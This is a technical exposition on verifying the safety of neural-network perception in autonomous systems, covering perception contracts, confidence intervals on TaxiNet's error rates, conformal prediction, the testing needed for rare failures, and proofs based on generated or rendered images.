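One can object that a perception contract solves nothing, because all the difficulty now lies in showing that the network meets it. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021, and the latest work has not removed the difficulty. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still validates conformance empirically, because the perception system and its dependence on the environment are so complex.

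The best reply is that engineers can test the claim that the estimate lies in M(s). A computer can check it in milliseconds for any image whose true state is known, whereas "the network sees correctly" can't be tested until someone defines "correctly". The claim is also weaker, since it allows the robot on a line to be wrong by 2 metres. If a test fails, it identifies a state and a set of conditions, such as the glare on the runway, that engineers can investigate.

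Stating the assumption exactly is itself an improvement on common practice. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers on controlling, verifying and monitoring physical systems run by computers, and extracted 423 assumptions. They treat an assumption as the bridge between a proof about a model and a claim about a real system:

(the model has the property) and (the assumption holds) ⇒ (the real system has the property).

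The survey counted only assumptions that could turn out to be false, and excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably". The surveyed papers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly. The survey recommends describing such assumptions and testing them. A perception contract describes an assumption about perception in a form that can be tested.

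But in several of these studies, the claim failed when tested. Passing would not have proved it either, because a finite sample can only support an estimate of how often the claim holds. The tests also covered very few conditions. In the landing simulator, "all conditions e" meant every combination of two numbers within fixed ranges, whereas at a real airport e also includes wet tarmac, a dirty lens and conditions nobody has thought of. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees make sense only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

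Contracts are useful beyond the safety proof, because they supply the kind of assumption about g that a sound answer needs. With a contract M(s), an estimate z narrows the possible states to

{ s : z ∈ M(s) }.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a controller that relies on a contract bounding the perception error. The controller infers the set of states the system might be in and chooses its action for the riskiest of them. For example, if the contract allows errors of up to 2 metres and the robot's estimated position is 1, the robot must be between −1 and 3. Since it has stayed in its safe set, which ends at 2, it must be between −1 and 2. If the network breaks the contract, the true state may be outside the inferred set, and the controller will then guard against risks in states the system isn't in.

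## Abstractions that are sound with a stated confidence

The safety theorem for a perception contract stops applying as soon as the network produces an estimate outside the contract, as it did in more than a quarter of the racing drone's samples. Engineers can instead include the network's errors and their frequencies in the abstract model and try to prove that accidents are rare. They estimate those frequencies from a sample, which may be unrepresentative, so they have to state how confident they are in the result.

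### What each probability ranges over

Peper and colleagues assume that the conditions e are random draws from a distribution E, so the system's runs follow an unknown distribution too. Their abstract model is a set of possible distributions over runs, with positions and estimates rounded to a grid. The model is a *sound abstraction* if the set contains the true distribution. This definition involves no confidence level, because the set either contains the true distribution or doesn't.

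Suppose a network misreads a heading exactly 4% of the time. A model that allows any rate from 3.5% to 5.3% includes the true rate, but one that fixes the rate at 4.3% excludes it, even though 4.3% is close.

A *statistically sound abstraction* is built by a procedure that yields a sound abstraction with probability at least 1 − a. The probability is over the data sets that the engineers might have collected, with the system and E held fixed. If a thousand teams each collected their own data and built a model with a = 0.05, we would expect at least 950 of the models to be sound, but no team could tell from its own data whether its model was sound.

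An abstraction built under one set of conditions can be a *statistically valid abstraction* under new conditions E′, such as a different airport. Engineers start with a prior belief about the system's error rates under E′ and update it with data collected there. The abstraction is valid with confidence 1 − c if, under the updated belief, the probability that the system's model lies inside it is at least 1 − c. This probability is over candidate models, with the data held fixed.

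The proof of safety adds one more probability, 1 − b, which ranges over runs. For the original conditions, the theorem of Peper and colleagues says

Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs [ the run is safe ] ≥ 1 − b ] ≥ 1 − a.

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs are safe. (The paper writes α, β and γ for a, b and c.) The theorem for new conditions has the same form, with c in place of a. The paper again writes the outer probability as a probability over data sets, but the theorem's definition and proof use the engineers' belief about models, so the conclusion depends on their prior as well as their data.

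### Turning TaxiNet's errors into probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues built their model of the taxiing aircraft from 11,108 images with known positions and headings. They counted how often TaxiNet confused one heading with another, treating a heading as "straight" if it was within about 12 degrees of the centre line's direction.

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right | Images |
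|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives an estimated probability. For example, when the aircraft is pointing left, the estimated probability that TaxiNet classifies it as straight is 91/2,101, or 4.3%. The model replaces the camera and the network with these probabilities, so it stays small even when the network is large.

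The network assigned 70% of headings and 62% of positions to the correct zone. It did worst at the edges of the taxiway, where an error matters most. Of the 398 images taken in the far-left zone, it placed 101 correctly, 145 in the left zone and 152 in the centre. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute its better results near the centre line to its training data, which mostly followed that line.

They also remark that the network makes no blatant errors, such as mistaking left for right, but their own counts don't quite support this. TaxiNet read four images from the left zone as right and four from the right zone as left. It also read 211 right-pointing aircraft as pointing left, though it never made the opposite heading error.

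Because each row has its own total, the model remains usable if the aircraft spends a larger share of its time in one zone than that zone's share of the test images. The model still depends on the light, the weather and everything else in e. The analysis assumes that the images for each state are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and Păsăreanu and colleagues describe relaxing this assumption as challenging.

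### Exact intervals, and errors that never occurred

The estimate of 4.3% is almost certainly not the exact error rate, so a model that uses it as a fixed number is almost certainly not sound. An *exact binomial interval*, or Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a range of rates. If k of n independent images show an error, the upper end of the 95% interval is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more errors would have that probability. For 91 errors in 2,101 images, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 5.3%. Unlike intervals from simpler formulas, it contains the true rate at least as often as stated, whatever the sample size.

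The method also works for errors that never occurred in the data. If TaxiNet reads a left-pointing aircraft as pointing right with probability p, the chance of seeing no such error in 2,101 independent images is (1 − p)²¹⁰¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 0.0014. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is therefore 0.14%, or about one image in 700.

These confidence levels apply to one interval at a time. The model is sound only if all its intervals contain the true rates, and TaxiNet's two tables of errors have 25 + 9 = 34 entries. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. That sum is 5% if each interval has a 0.05/34 chance of being wrong. The limit on the unobserved heading error then rises from 0.14% to 0.31%.

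Peper and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, divides the 5% chance of error among the possible readings in one state, but not among the states. Their first example has 576 states, so up to about 29 of them could be expected to have a wrong interval. The algorithm also creates intervals only for readings that occurred. Their theorem is unaffected because it assumes statistical soundness, but the printed algorithm does not establish that soundness.

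Păsăreanu and colleagues also left unobserved readings out of their interval analysis, because including them made it much slower. Leaving them out assumes that these readings have a probability of exactly zero, which no finite sample can show. In the one case where they compared both versions, the results were very close, but the computation took 141 seconds with the unobserved readings and 6 seconds without.

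That comparison is a weak test of the omission. In the published code, the aircraft starts on the centre line pointing straight ahead and makes only two moves in this case, so it never has to steer back from the edge of the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest trying to prove that the unobserved readings are impossible. Such a proof would have to cover every image the camera can produce in that state, which again requires g.

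### The worst case over the intervals

An *interval Markov model* gives its probabilities as intervals. It represents every ordinary probabilistic model whose probabilities lie within those intervals, and a model checker searches for the one in which an accident is most likely.

In the earlier example, the aircraft is in the far-left zone and pointing left, and only a right turn is safe. The dangerous readings are "centre, straight" and any with the aircraft on the right or pointing right. The table below gives a 95% interval for each reading, with the left zones merged and the right zones merged.

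| Reading | Count | 95% interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position: left or far left | 246 of 398 | 56.8–66.6% | 56.8% |
| Position: centre | 152 of 398 | 33.4–43.2% | 42.3% |
| Position: right or far right | 0 of 398 | 0–0.9% | 0.9% |
| Heading: left | 2,010 of 2,101 | 94.7–96.5% | 94.7% |
| Heading: straight | 91 of 2,101 | 3.5–5.3% | 5.1% |
| Heading: right | 0 of 2,101 | 0–0.2% | 0.2% |

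The worst case can be computed by first giving every reading the lowest probability in its interval. The remaining probability goes to the most dangerous reading until it reaches the upper end of its interval, then to the next most dangerous, until the total is 100%. For the position, the right-hand zones receive 0.9 percentage points first and the centre receives the rest.

The taxiing model treats errors in position and heading as independent, so the chance that the next move is unsafe is about

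0.9% + 0.2% + 42.3% × 5.1% = 3.3%.

Leaving out the readings that were never observed cuts the worst-case risk in this state by almost a third, to 43.2% × 5.3%, or 2.3%, mostly because only 398 images show an aircraft in the far-left zone. The plain estimates give 1.7%.

The model checker extends this to many steps by working backwards. Let W_k(s) be the worst-case probability of reaching an error within k steps from state s. W₀(s) is 1 if s is an error state and 0 otherwise, and error states keep the value 1. For every other state,

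W_{k+1}(s) = max Σ p(z) × W_k(move(s, z)),

where the sum runs over all readings z, and the maximum is over all probabilities p that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. The most dangerous reading is now the one that leads to the state with the largest W_k. The calculation may use different probabilities each time the aircraft returns to the same state, although a real system with fixed error rates would not. This makes the bound more pessimistic but not wrong.

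A grid square also contains many exact positions, so one steering action may lead from it to several neighbouring squares. The checker takes the worst case among these squares too. The taxiing model is simpler here because it gives each action a single next zone.

Confidence intervals can make the computation much harder, depending on the method. With plain estimates, Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed a horizon of 30 in under a tenth of a second. Their tool for confidence intervals, which first derives one algebraic formula for the whole system, could not get beyond a horizon of 4 in two hours.

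### Error rates that change within a zone

The intervals above describe the average error rate in a zone. TaxiNet's far-left zone runs from 4.8 to 8 metres from the centre line, and the network may not make the same errors at both ends.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, show why this matters with a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. In their first experiment, the probability of detecting the obstacle at a distance of x metres is

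1 / (1 + e^{0.1(x − 35)}).

This gives 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. If the model has one zone for all distances from 30 to 40 metres, the average there is about 50%. As the data grows, the exact interval shrinks towards 50% and soon excludes the true rate at both ends of the zone, which makes the model unsound.

Cleaveland and colleagues therefore widen each interval. They fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it rises or falls within the zone, and extend the interval by that amount in both directions. Here the curve changes by 24 points, so an interval close to 50% becomes roughly 25% to 75%. They also divide the permitted chance of error among the zones. Small zones need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their intervals are wider before this step.

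Cleaveland and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true detection rate changes within each zone by no more than the fitted curve does. This is nearly certain in their first experiment, because the true rate follows a curve of the type they fitted. For a real detector, nobody knows the true curve. They say the assumption largely held in their studies and leave a theoretical analysis of it to future work.

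The next experiment used the detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. Five hundred slow approaches to a parked red Toyota Prius produced the 181,000 images used to build the model. In 500 runs of the braking system to check the model, each starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash rate between 62% and 70%. The model's safety range contained the true value for every zone width tested. The ranges from models with plain estimates never contained it, and those from models with unwidened intervals did so only when the zones were small.

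This is good evidence for the method, since it correctly described a bad braking system. But the ranges were quite wide when the zones were large. Errors that never occurred are also difficult to include, because the algorithms that Cleaveland and colleagues rely on require every interval to start above zero, unless it is exactly [0, 0]. The model must therefore either omit an unobserved reading or give it a small positive lower limit that the data don't support.

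### Bright and dark taxiways

Lighting can change the error rates far more than position within a zone does. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and counts the errors separately. The network got 91% of headings right in bright images and 54% in dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre zone and pointing straight ahead, the network read dark images as "centre, pointing left" 621 times and correctly 499 times.

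They then computed the worst-case chance of an error over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9.

| Light in the two periods | Worst-case chance of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% |

The pooled model acts as if the lighting were chosen at random for each photograph, in proportion to the bright and dark images in the data, but an aircraft that taxis at night is in the dark for the whole run. The model's figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

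Engineers may not know the order of light and dark in advance, so Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for any order. They look for a set of starting conditions with two properties. From any of them, one period in either light causes an error with probability at most ε, and if no error occurs, the aircraft ends the period within the same set. The chance of surviving k periods is then at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the chance of an error is at most

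1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

Watson and colleagues found such a set for TaxiNet, with ε = 0.306. The bound on the error probability is 52% for two periods and 97% for ten, too high to justify taxiing this aircraft in the dark. They note that the bound isn't tight and advise treating the high error probabilities with caution because the model is coarse.

Counting separately for each scenario corrects a serious mistake in the pooled model, but an expert has to name the scenarios first. The bound covers any sequence of bright and dark periods but does not cover fog. Watson and colleagues also use estimates without intervals, so their models are not statistically sound. Adding exact intervals to their scenarios would fix this, but the intervals would be wider because each scenario has fewer images.

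### Testing an abstraction in new conditions

Statistical validity is meant for conditions that differ from the original ones. Peper and colleagues first tested it without a camera, using a simulated agent that has to come within 2 units of a target in a 12-by-12-unit area. The agent knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the target's. The team built an interval model from 200 estimates in each of the 576 grid squares, then collected new data in the original conditions and in shifted ones, where the estimates had a constant bias.

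For each square, they counted the new readings and used the counts to update a prior that treats all sets of error rates as equally likely. They then drew random sets of error rates from the updated distribution and recorded what share fell within the old intervals. They call the median of these shares over all squares the conformance confidence. It was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests under the original conditions, and 0 in all ten shifted environments.

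The separation is perfect, but the shifts were large. The smallest, 2.45 units, was more than the radius of the target area and cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model. They counted an environment as outside only if its success rate was clearly incompatible with the model checker's range of 58% to 100%, so an environment in which the agent failed one time in three would not have counted.

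A median conformance of 0.78 also does not give the 78% confidence that the theorem could use, because the theorem requires the error rates in all squares to lie within their intervals at once. Up to half the squares could have a conformance of zero without changing the median. The updated beliefs about different squares are independent, so even if every one of the 576 squares had a conformance of 0.78, the joint figure would be 0.78⁵⁷⁶, or about 10⁻⁶². Peper and colleagues chose the median because squares with few observations pull the minimum down, which is reasonable for an alarm that detects a change.

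In a second study, a network used noisy images to estimate the position of a simulated car in a valley. Model checking guaranteed a 99.9% chance of reaching the hilltop from certain starting points. At one of these, the car was only about four steps from the goal and already moving at top speed. Peper and colleagues say the main limitation is the size of the models.

Data from the new conditions are the right remedy for a known change, but they don't help with a change that comes after the test. If the change is small, we can still bound the increase in the accident rate. The rate rises by at most d if no event is more than d more likely in the new conditions than in the old. Accidents are among those events, though, so showing that d is tiny takes at least as much data as testing the accident rate in the new conditions directly.

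### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces an error bound directly from examples, without a table of zones. Suppose engineers have 99 images with reference values and record the network's error on each. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the 95th as the bound q. If the next image comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is at most q.

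In general, with n images and a permitted failure rate δ, q is the error in place

⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument needs no assumption about the network or about how its errors are spread. It needs only *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the n + 1 images is equally likely. The result works like a perception contract in which M(s) contains all estimates within q of the true value, except that the network may break it with probability δ.

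The 95% is a probability over the random draw of both the 99 test images and the new one. Once the engineers have fixed q, its actual success rate may be higher or lower than 95%. With 99 images, about one set in 40 gives a bound that covers fewer than 90% of new images. Engineers who want confidence in the particular bound they have computed need a larger q or more images.

The 95% is also an average over scenes. If a tenth of the images are dark, a bound that holds for every bright image but only half of the dark ones still covers 95% overall, though it gives little assurance about a person crossing the road at night. Such differences occur between the bright and dark TaxiNet images. The usual remedy is to compute a separate bound for each group, as with the scenarios above. This works for groups that someone has identified and that have enough images.

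This reply does not extend to single scenes. Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage for each individual scene without assuming anything about how errors vary between scenes. The exact same scene almost never appears twice, so the test images almost certainly don't include the next one, and they give no evidence of whether the network's error on it will be ten centimetres or ten kilometres. The method's bound has to cover both cases, which makes it useless. To get a useful bound for an individual scene, engineers have to assume that similar scenes lead to similar errors, as Cleaveland and colleagues do with their fitted curve.

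### Frames that resemble each other

Exact confidence intervals assume that the images are independent, but consecutive frames are not. The 181,000 images of the parked Prius came from 500 approaches, with about nine images per approach for every five metres. If the detector returns the same result for all nine, a five-metre zone has 500 independent observations instead of 4,300, and its interval should be almost three times as wide.

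Dependence matters even more when the model predicts runs. Suppose a car hits someone only if its detector misses the person in three consecutive frames, and the designer wants at most a 0.001 chance of this per hour. At 10 frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames. If misses are independent with probability p, it is enough that

36,000 × p³ ≤ 0.001,

which allows a miss rate of 0.3%. About 990 independent frames without a miss would establish that rate with 95% confidence.

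Now suppose that after one miss the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9, which is a mild assumption for a man carrying a sheet of plywood. The condition becomes 36,000 × p × 0.9 × 0.9 ≤ 0.001, so p must be below 3.4 in 100 million. The same confidence requires 87 million independent frames. An interval Markov model whose state contains only the current position corresponds to the first calculation, because it draws a fresh reading at every step. Engineers can add previous readings to the state, but the number of states and the data required then grow quickly.

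Conformal prediction is a simpler way to avoid the problem. The engineers record 99 whole runs, note the largest error in each, and take the 95th smallest of these as q. With probability 95%, no error in the next run exceeds q. The frames within a run may depend on each other in any way, since only the runs have to be exchangeable. The bound applies to every estimate in a run, as a contract requires.

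The runs must come from the system that will be in use. If the engineers make the controller more cautious after computing the error bound q, the car visits different positions and the camera takes different pictures, so the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Also, 99 runs cannot guarantee a failure rate below 1%, because the bound would have to exceed the largest error in those runs. For a rate of one in a thousand, the engineers need at least 999 runs.

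### How much testing a rare failure requires

Many safety requirements are much stricter than one failure in a thousand runs. Take a system in which a single bad frame can cause an accident, and suppose the accident rate must be at most 0.001 per hour. By the union bound, it is enough that the error rate per frame is at most

0.001 / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁸,

or 2.8 in 100 million. The union bound holds however the frames depend on each other. To show that rate with 95% confidence, a test without any errors needs n independent frames, where

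(1 − 2.8 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05.

This gives about 108 million frames. A test that tolerates one error needs about 171 million. Someone also has to label each frame with its reference value, and if one label in 100,000 is wrong, over a thousand of the 108 million frames will show a false error or hide a real one.

At 10 frames a second, 108 million frames take 3,000 hours, or 125 days, to record. Frames in a continuous recording are not independent, but the engineers can count hours instead. About 3,000 error-free hours support an error rate of at most 0.001 per hour with the same confidence, provided the hours are independent of one another. This assumption is weaker and requires no extra recording time. The hours must still be a fair sample of the deployment distribution, so 3,000 hours of summer afternoons in one town would not be enough.

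The required test time is inversely proportional to the target failure rate. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, a test would need three billion error-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of a thousand cars would still need 340 years. If the developers retrain the network halfway through, the hours completed with the old network don't automatically count toward the new one.

Engineers can reduce these numbers by counting only harmful errors, as a perception contract does, so that a mistake of a few centimetres does not end the test. They can also add a second sensor. If two detectors each miss a person in one frame in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person in one frame in 100 million. But showing that the misses are independent at that level takes as much testing as before, and darkness or heavy rain may affect both detectors at once.

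A prior belief can also replace some of the data. Under the uniform prior that Peper and colleagues use, with three possible readings, TaxiNet's unobserved heading error has an expected rate of 1 in 2,104. Engineers who have reason to think the error is much rarer can choose a prior that reflects this and get a lower estimate. The estimate then depends mostly on that reason, because one can hardly distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion with 2,101 images.

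Engineers can also generate the 108 million images in a simulator, but how far the confidence level then applies to a real camera depends on how well the simulator reproduces g.

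## Proofs relative to a model of how images are formed

A simulator that generates test images contains a formal substitute for g. With such a substitute, a verifier doesn't have to sample images one at a time. It can follow a whole range of scenes through the camera and the network to the controller, which is what the missing proof needed. Write ĝ for the substitute. It computes an image from the state s and a list u of adjustable settings, such as the brightness of the scene, which may take any values in a stated range U. Every step of

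h(ĝ(s, u))

is arithmetic, and the verifier tries to prove that the loop is safe for every starting state and every u in U.

The result applies to a real camera if the model covers the real images:

for every s and e, some u in U gives ĝ(s, u) = g(s, e).

Proving this *coverage condition* would require a definition of g, so it remains an assumption for any real camera. The models differ in how many scenes they describe and in how plausible the condition is for each.

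### From a range of positions to a range of images

We can illustrate the calculation with the robot on a line, which at each step moves back towards the centre by half its estimated distance from it. Suppose the robot's camera looks at a painted centre line. By perspective, the painted line appears 4x pixels from the middle of the image when the robot is x metres from it. A pixel is 1 if the painted line falls in it and 0 otherwise.

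Suppose a verifier must cover every position from 0.6 to 0.9 metres. The line then appears between 2.4 and 3.6 pixels from the middle, so it falls in either pixel 2 (from 2 to 3) or pixel 3 (from 3 to 4). The simplest description of these images lets each of these two pixels be 0 or 1 and sets all others to 0. It over-approximates them because it also includes an image with both pixels lit and one with neither lit.

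Let the network's estimate be z = 0.625p₂ + 0.875p₃, where p₂ and p₃ are the two pixel values. From the simple description, the verifier can conclude only that z lies between 0 and 1.5, so the next position x − 0.5z lies between −0.15 and 0.9. This bound is sound but doesn't show that the robot gets any closer to the line. If the verifier splits the positions at 0.75, only pixel 2 can light up below the split and only pixel 3 above it. The estimate is then exactly 0.625 or 0.875, so the next position lies between 0.29 and 0.46. The proof covers infinitely many positions without requiring any collected images.

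Santa Cruz and Shoukry made this kind of calculation for a landing aircraft in *NNLander-VeriF* (2022). They modelled an ideal pinhole camera with 16 by 16 black-or-white pixels, and a runway made of two painted edges 40 metres apart and 3 kilometres long. Perspective requires dividing by distance, which the networks that verifiers handle best cannot compute exactly. They therefore described the aircraft's position by the points where the ends of the runway would appear in the image. In these coordinates, additions and max(x, 0) are enough to test whether a runway edge crosses the side of a pixel.

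The camera thus becomes a neural network whose weights come from geometry instead of training, with 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge. Santa Cruz and Shoukry joined it to the front of the controller, so that an existing verifier could analyse the two as one network. (Their rule leaves out a runway edge so distant that it fits inside one pixel, because it crosses none of that pixel's sides.)

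They divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes. For each cube, they calculated how far the controller's command could differ from its command at the centre before the aircraft might enter a specified unsafe state. The verifier then checked that the difference stayed within that limit. This took 76 seconds per cube on average, or about three and a half days for the whole grid. They reported times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500, and found the controller safe. The safety analysis covered 20 steps of a tenth of a second each, or two seconds of flight.

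The model includes only the two runway edges. It has no settings u, so each state gives exactly one image, without noise, shadows or grass. No real camera produces such images, so to use this controller, engineers would need another program that finds the edges in a photograph, and that program would also need a soundness proof.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, allow several objects that move separately. They give each object its own layer, with a mask α that is 1 where the object covers the background and 0 elsewhere. For one object with colours Y₁ in front of a background Y₀, the image is

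αY₁ + (1 − α)Y₀.

When the state changes, the mask and the colours rotate or shift together. In Acrobot, a pendulum with two linked arms, each arm rotates by its own angle, and the second also shifts with the end of the first.

For a given range of angles, their method first bounds every pixel in each layer and blends the layers to bound the whole image. It then bounds the commands the controller can give in response to those images, and finally the states those commands can lead to. Repeating the calculation gives the possible states at later steps. They applied it to Acrobot and two other standard control exercises, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the Acrobot images for a single step took 26 seconds. The bounds loosened with every step and tended to be looser at higher resolutions.

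In these exercises, a drawing program replaces the camera. The coverage condition therefore relates two pieces of software, and one could in principle prove it. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality. Their method also requires the scene to separate into known objects, and a street scene does not.

### Images from a learned generator

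Geometry predicts where a runway marking appears in an image but not what worn paint looks like. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, produced the images with a trained *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a second network learns to distinguish them from the training images, while the generator learns to produce images that the second network misclassifies. Their generator takes as input the taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two extra numbers, which account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

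Katz and colleagues trained their first generator on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The controller read each image as 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 values instead of the original 216,000. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists this reduction among the simplifications that made verification tractable. Katz and colleagues also replaced the generator with a simpler network that imitates it, because most verification tools could not handle the original.

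They then joined the generator to the controller and divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could choose, over all states in the cell and all values of the extra numbers. They used these angles and the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error is guaranteed to stay on it. If its initial heading error is below 10 degrees, its possible states shrink within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the runway's edge and pointing outwards.

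All this holds for images that the generator can produce. To measure how well those cover the training images, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest image to each training image that the generator can produce for the same state. They define the generator's *recall* as the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance. The search is rigorous because the generator is just arithmetic. But the generator learned from those same training images, which came from a simulator, so recall does not measure the gap between generated images and those from a camera on a real runway.

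One of Katz and colleagues' generators shows why they needed to measure recall. It had learned to produce only images from the gaps between the dashes, a common fault known as *mode collapse*. A proof with this generator would have covered only an aircraft that never passes a dash. Its recall was visibly worse, and they used another generator.

They also narrowed the range of the extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, after their first verification results showed that the generator often produced odd artefacts near the ends of the range. This was reasonable and hardly changed the recall. But every such cut shrinks U and weakens the theorem, and it is tempting to cut wherever a proof fails.

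### Settings with a physical meaning

The two extra numbers don't correspond to anything an engineer can measure, so nobody can tell which conditions the range ±0.8 covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replaced them with physical quantities such as the lighting. A network that generates images of an environment in this way is often called a *world model*. In theirs, the physical quantities rescale and shift whole channels of the image, while the geometry depends only on the state. The verifier lets these quantities change freely at every step, which is pessimistic but covers any sequence of light and dark.

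They compared their generators with the earlier GANs on images that the new generators had not trained on. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images.

| Task | Generator | Parameters | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN used in the 2021 proof | 232,000 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.713 |
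| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.823 |

In the braking task, a car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and its controller receives a 32-by-32-pixel image 20 times a second. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. With the grey GAN, their verifier proved 6,536 cells safe and found an unsafe run from each of the other 3,464. An earlier attempt by Cai and colleagues had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

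Most of the unsafe runs have little to do with the camera. According to the published constants, the car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², which is too little to stop in time from just under a third of the starting states, however good the perception is.

Every cell has an answer, but only for the generator with the lowest similarity in the table. After 550 hours on the more faithful colour world model, the verifier had proved 4,677 cells safe and found unsafe runs from 3,498, with 1,825 still open. That result also depends on a simpler perception network than the one in the original benchmark. The simpler network's distance estimates are off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for the original. But in about ten hours the verifier could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with the original, which gives engineers who want a proof some reason to choose a less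 accurate network.

### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

Engineers can also reconstruct a particular place from photographs. *Gaussian splatting* represents a scene as a large number of coloured, partly transparent blobs, called splats, whose positions, shapes and colours a program fits to the photographs. The program can then draw the scene from new camera positions. If splat i has colour cᵢ and covers a pixel with opacity aᵢ, the colour of the pixel is

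Σ aᵢ cᵢ × Π (1 − aⱼ),

where the sum runs over all splats and the product over the splats j in front of splat i.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on every pixel for a continuous range of camera positions and angles. This is difficult partly because the order of the splats can change as the camera moves. Suppose a red splat and a blue splat each have opacity 0.8, and either may be in front. The red splat contributes 0.8 to the pixel if it is in front and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it is behind. A method that sorts the splats and bounds each place in the order separately would allow red in both places and add the two contributions to get 0.96. *Abstract Rendering* instead compares the splats in pairs, so that each splat counts only once, which gives the correct maximum of 0.8.

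They proved that their bounds contain every image that the splatting program can draw from the given range of cameras and scenes, but the bounds can be loose. When the camera moved by 10 centimetres in front of a Lego bulldozer, the upper and lower bounds differed by 0.85 on average, on a scale where black and white differ by 1.73. Random samples from the same range differed by 0.31. For a reconstruction of a real garden, the figures were 1.10 and 0.08, so the bounds allowed many images that the program never draws. Dividing the range of cameras into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes longer.

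A later version, also titled *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), passes the bounds to networks that classify images, detect objects or estimate the camera's position. It also handles neural radiance fields, in which a network stores the colour and opacity of every point in the scene. In one example, the camera circles an aeroplane, and the method finds the angles from which the classifier provably labels the image "aeroplane".

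Unlike a proof of local robustness, this proof establishes that the answer is correct. Someone has to label the object an aeroplane only once, and the label applies to every view of it, so the lack of a pixel definition of "aeroplane" doesn't matter here. But the proof covers only this aeroplane, in this place, with whatever variations the engineers have added to the scene, so a second aeroplane needs another reconstruction.

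The reconstruction may also differ from the place, particularly when viewed from positions where nobody took a photograph. *Abstract Rendering* bounds the images the program draws, but not how far they differ from the place. *QuantileGS* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound that error, so its bound holds with a stated probability rather than for every view.

### A network that reads coordinates

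The coverage condition disappears if the network never receives an image. Suppose the environment is a formal model to begin with, and the network turns exact coordinates into a symbol. For a person b metres ahead of a car and a metres to one side, let the network compute

4 − max(b, 0) − 2max(a, 0) − 2max(−a, 0)

and output "in the way" if the result is positive. For people ahead of the car, this happens exactly when b + 2|a| < 4. The region for the symbol is therefore a triangle, 4 metres wide at the car and 4 metres long.

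If the car must react to anyone within 1 metre to either side and 3 metres ahead, the verifier can compare this rectangle with the triangle. The rectangle's far corners lie outside the triangle, so the network outputs "clear" for someone 3 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side. Changing the 4 to 5.1 fixes this, and soundness can then be proved. The same calculation works for larger networks built from additions and max(x, 0), because such a network divides its inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides and computes one linear formula in each.

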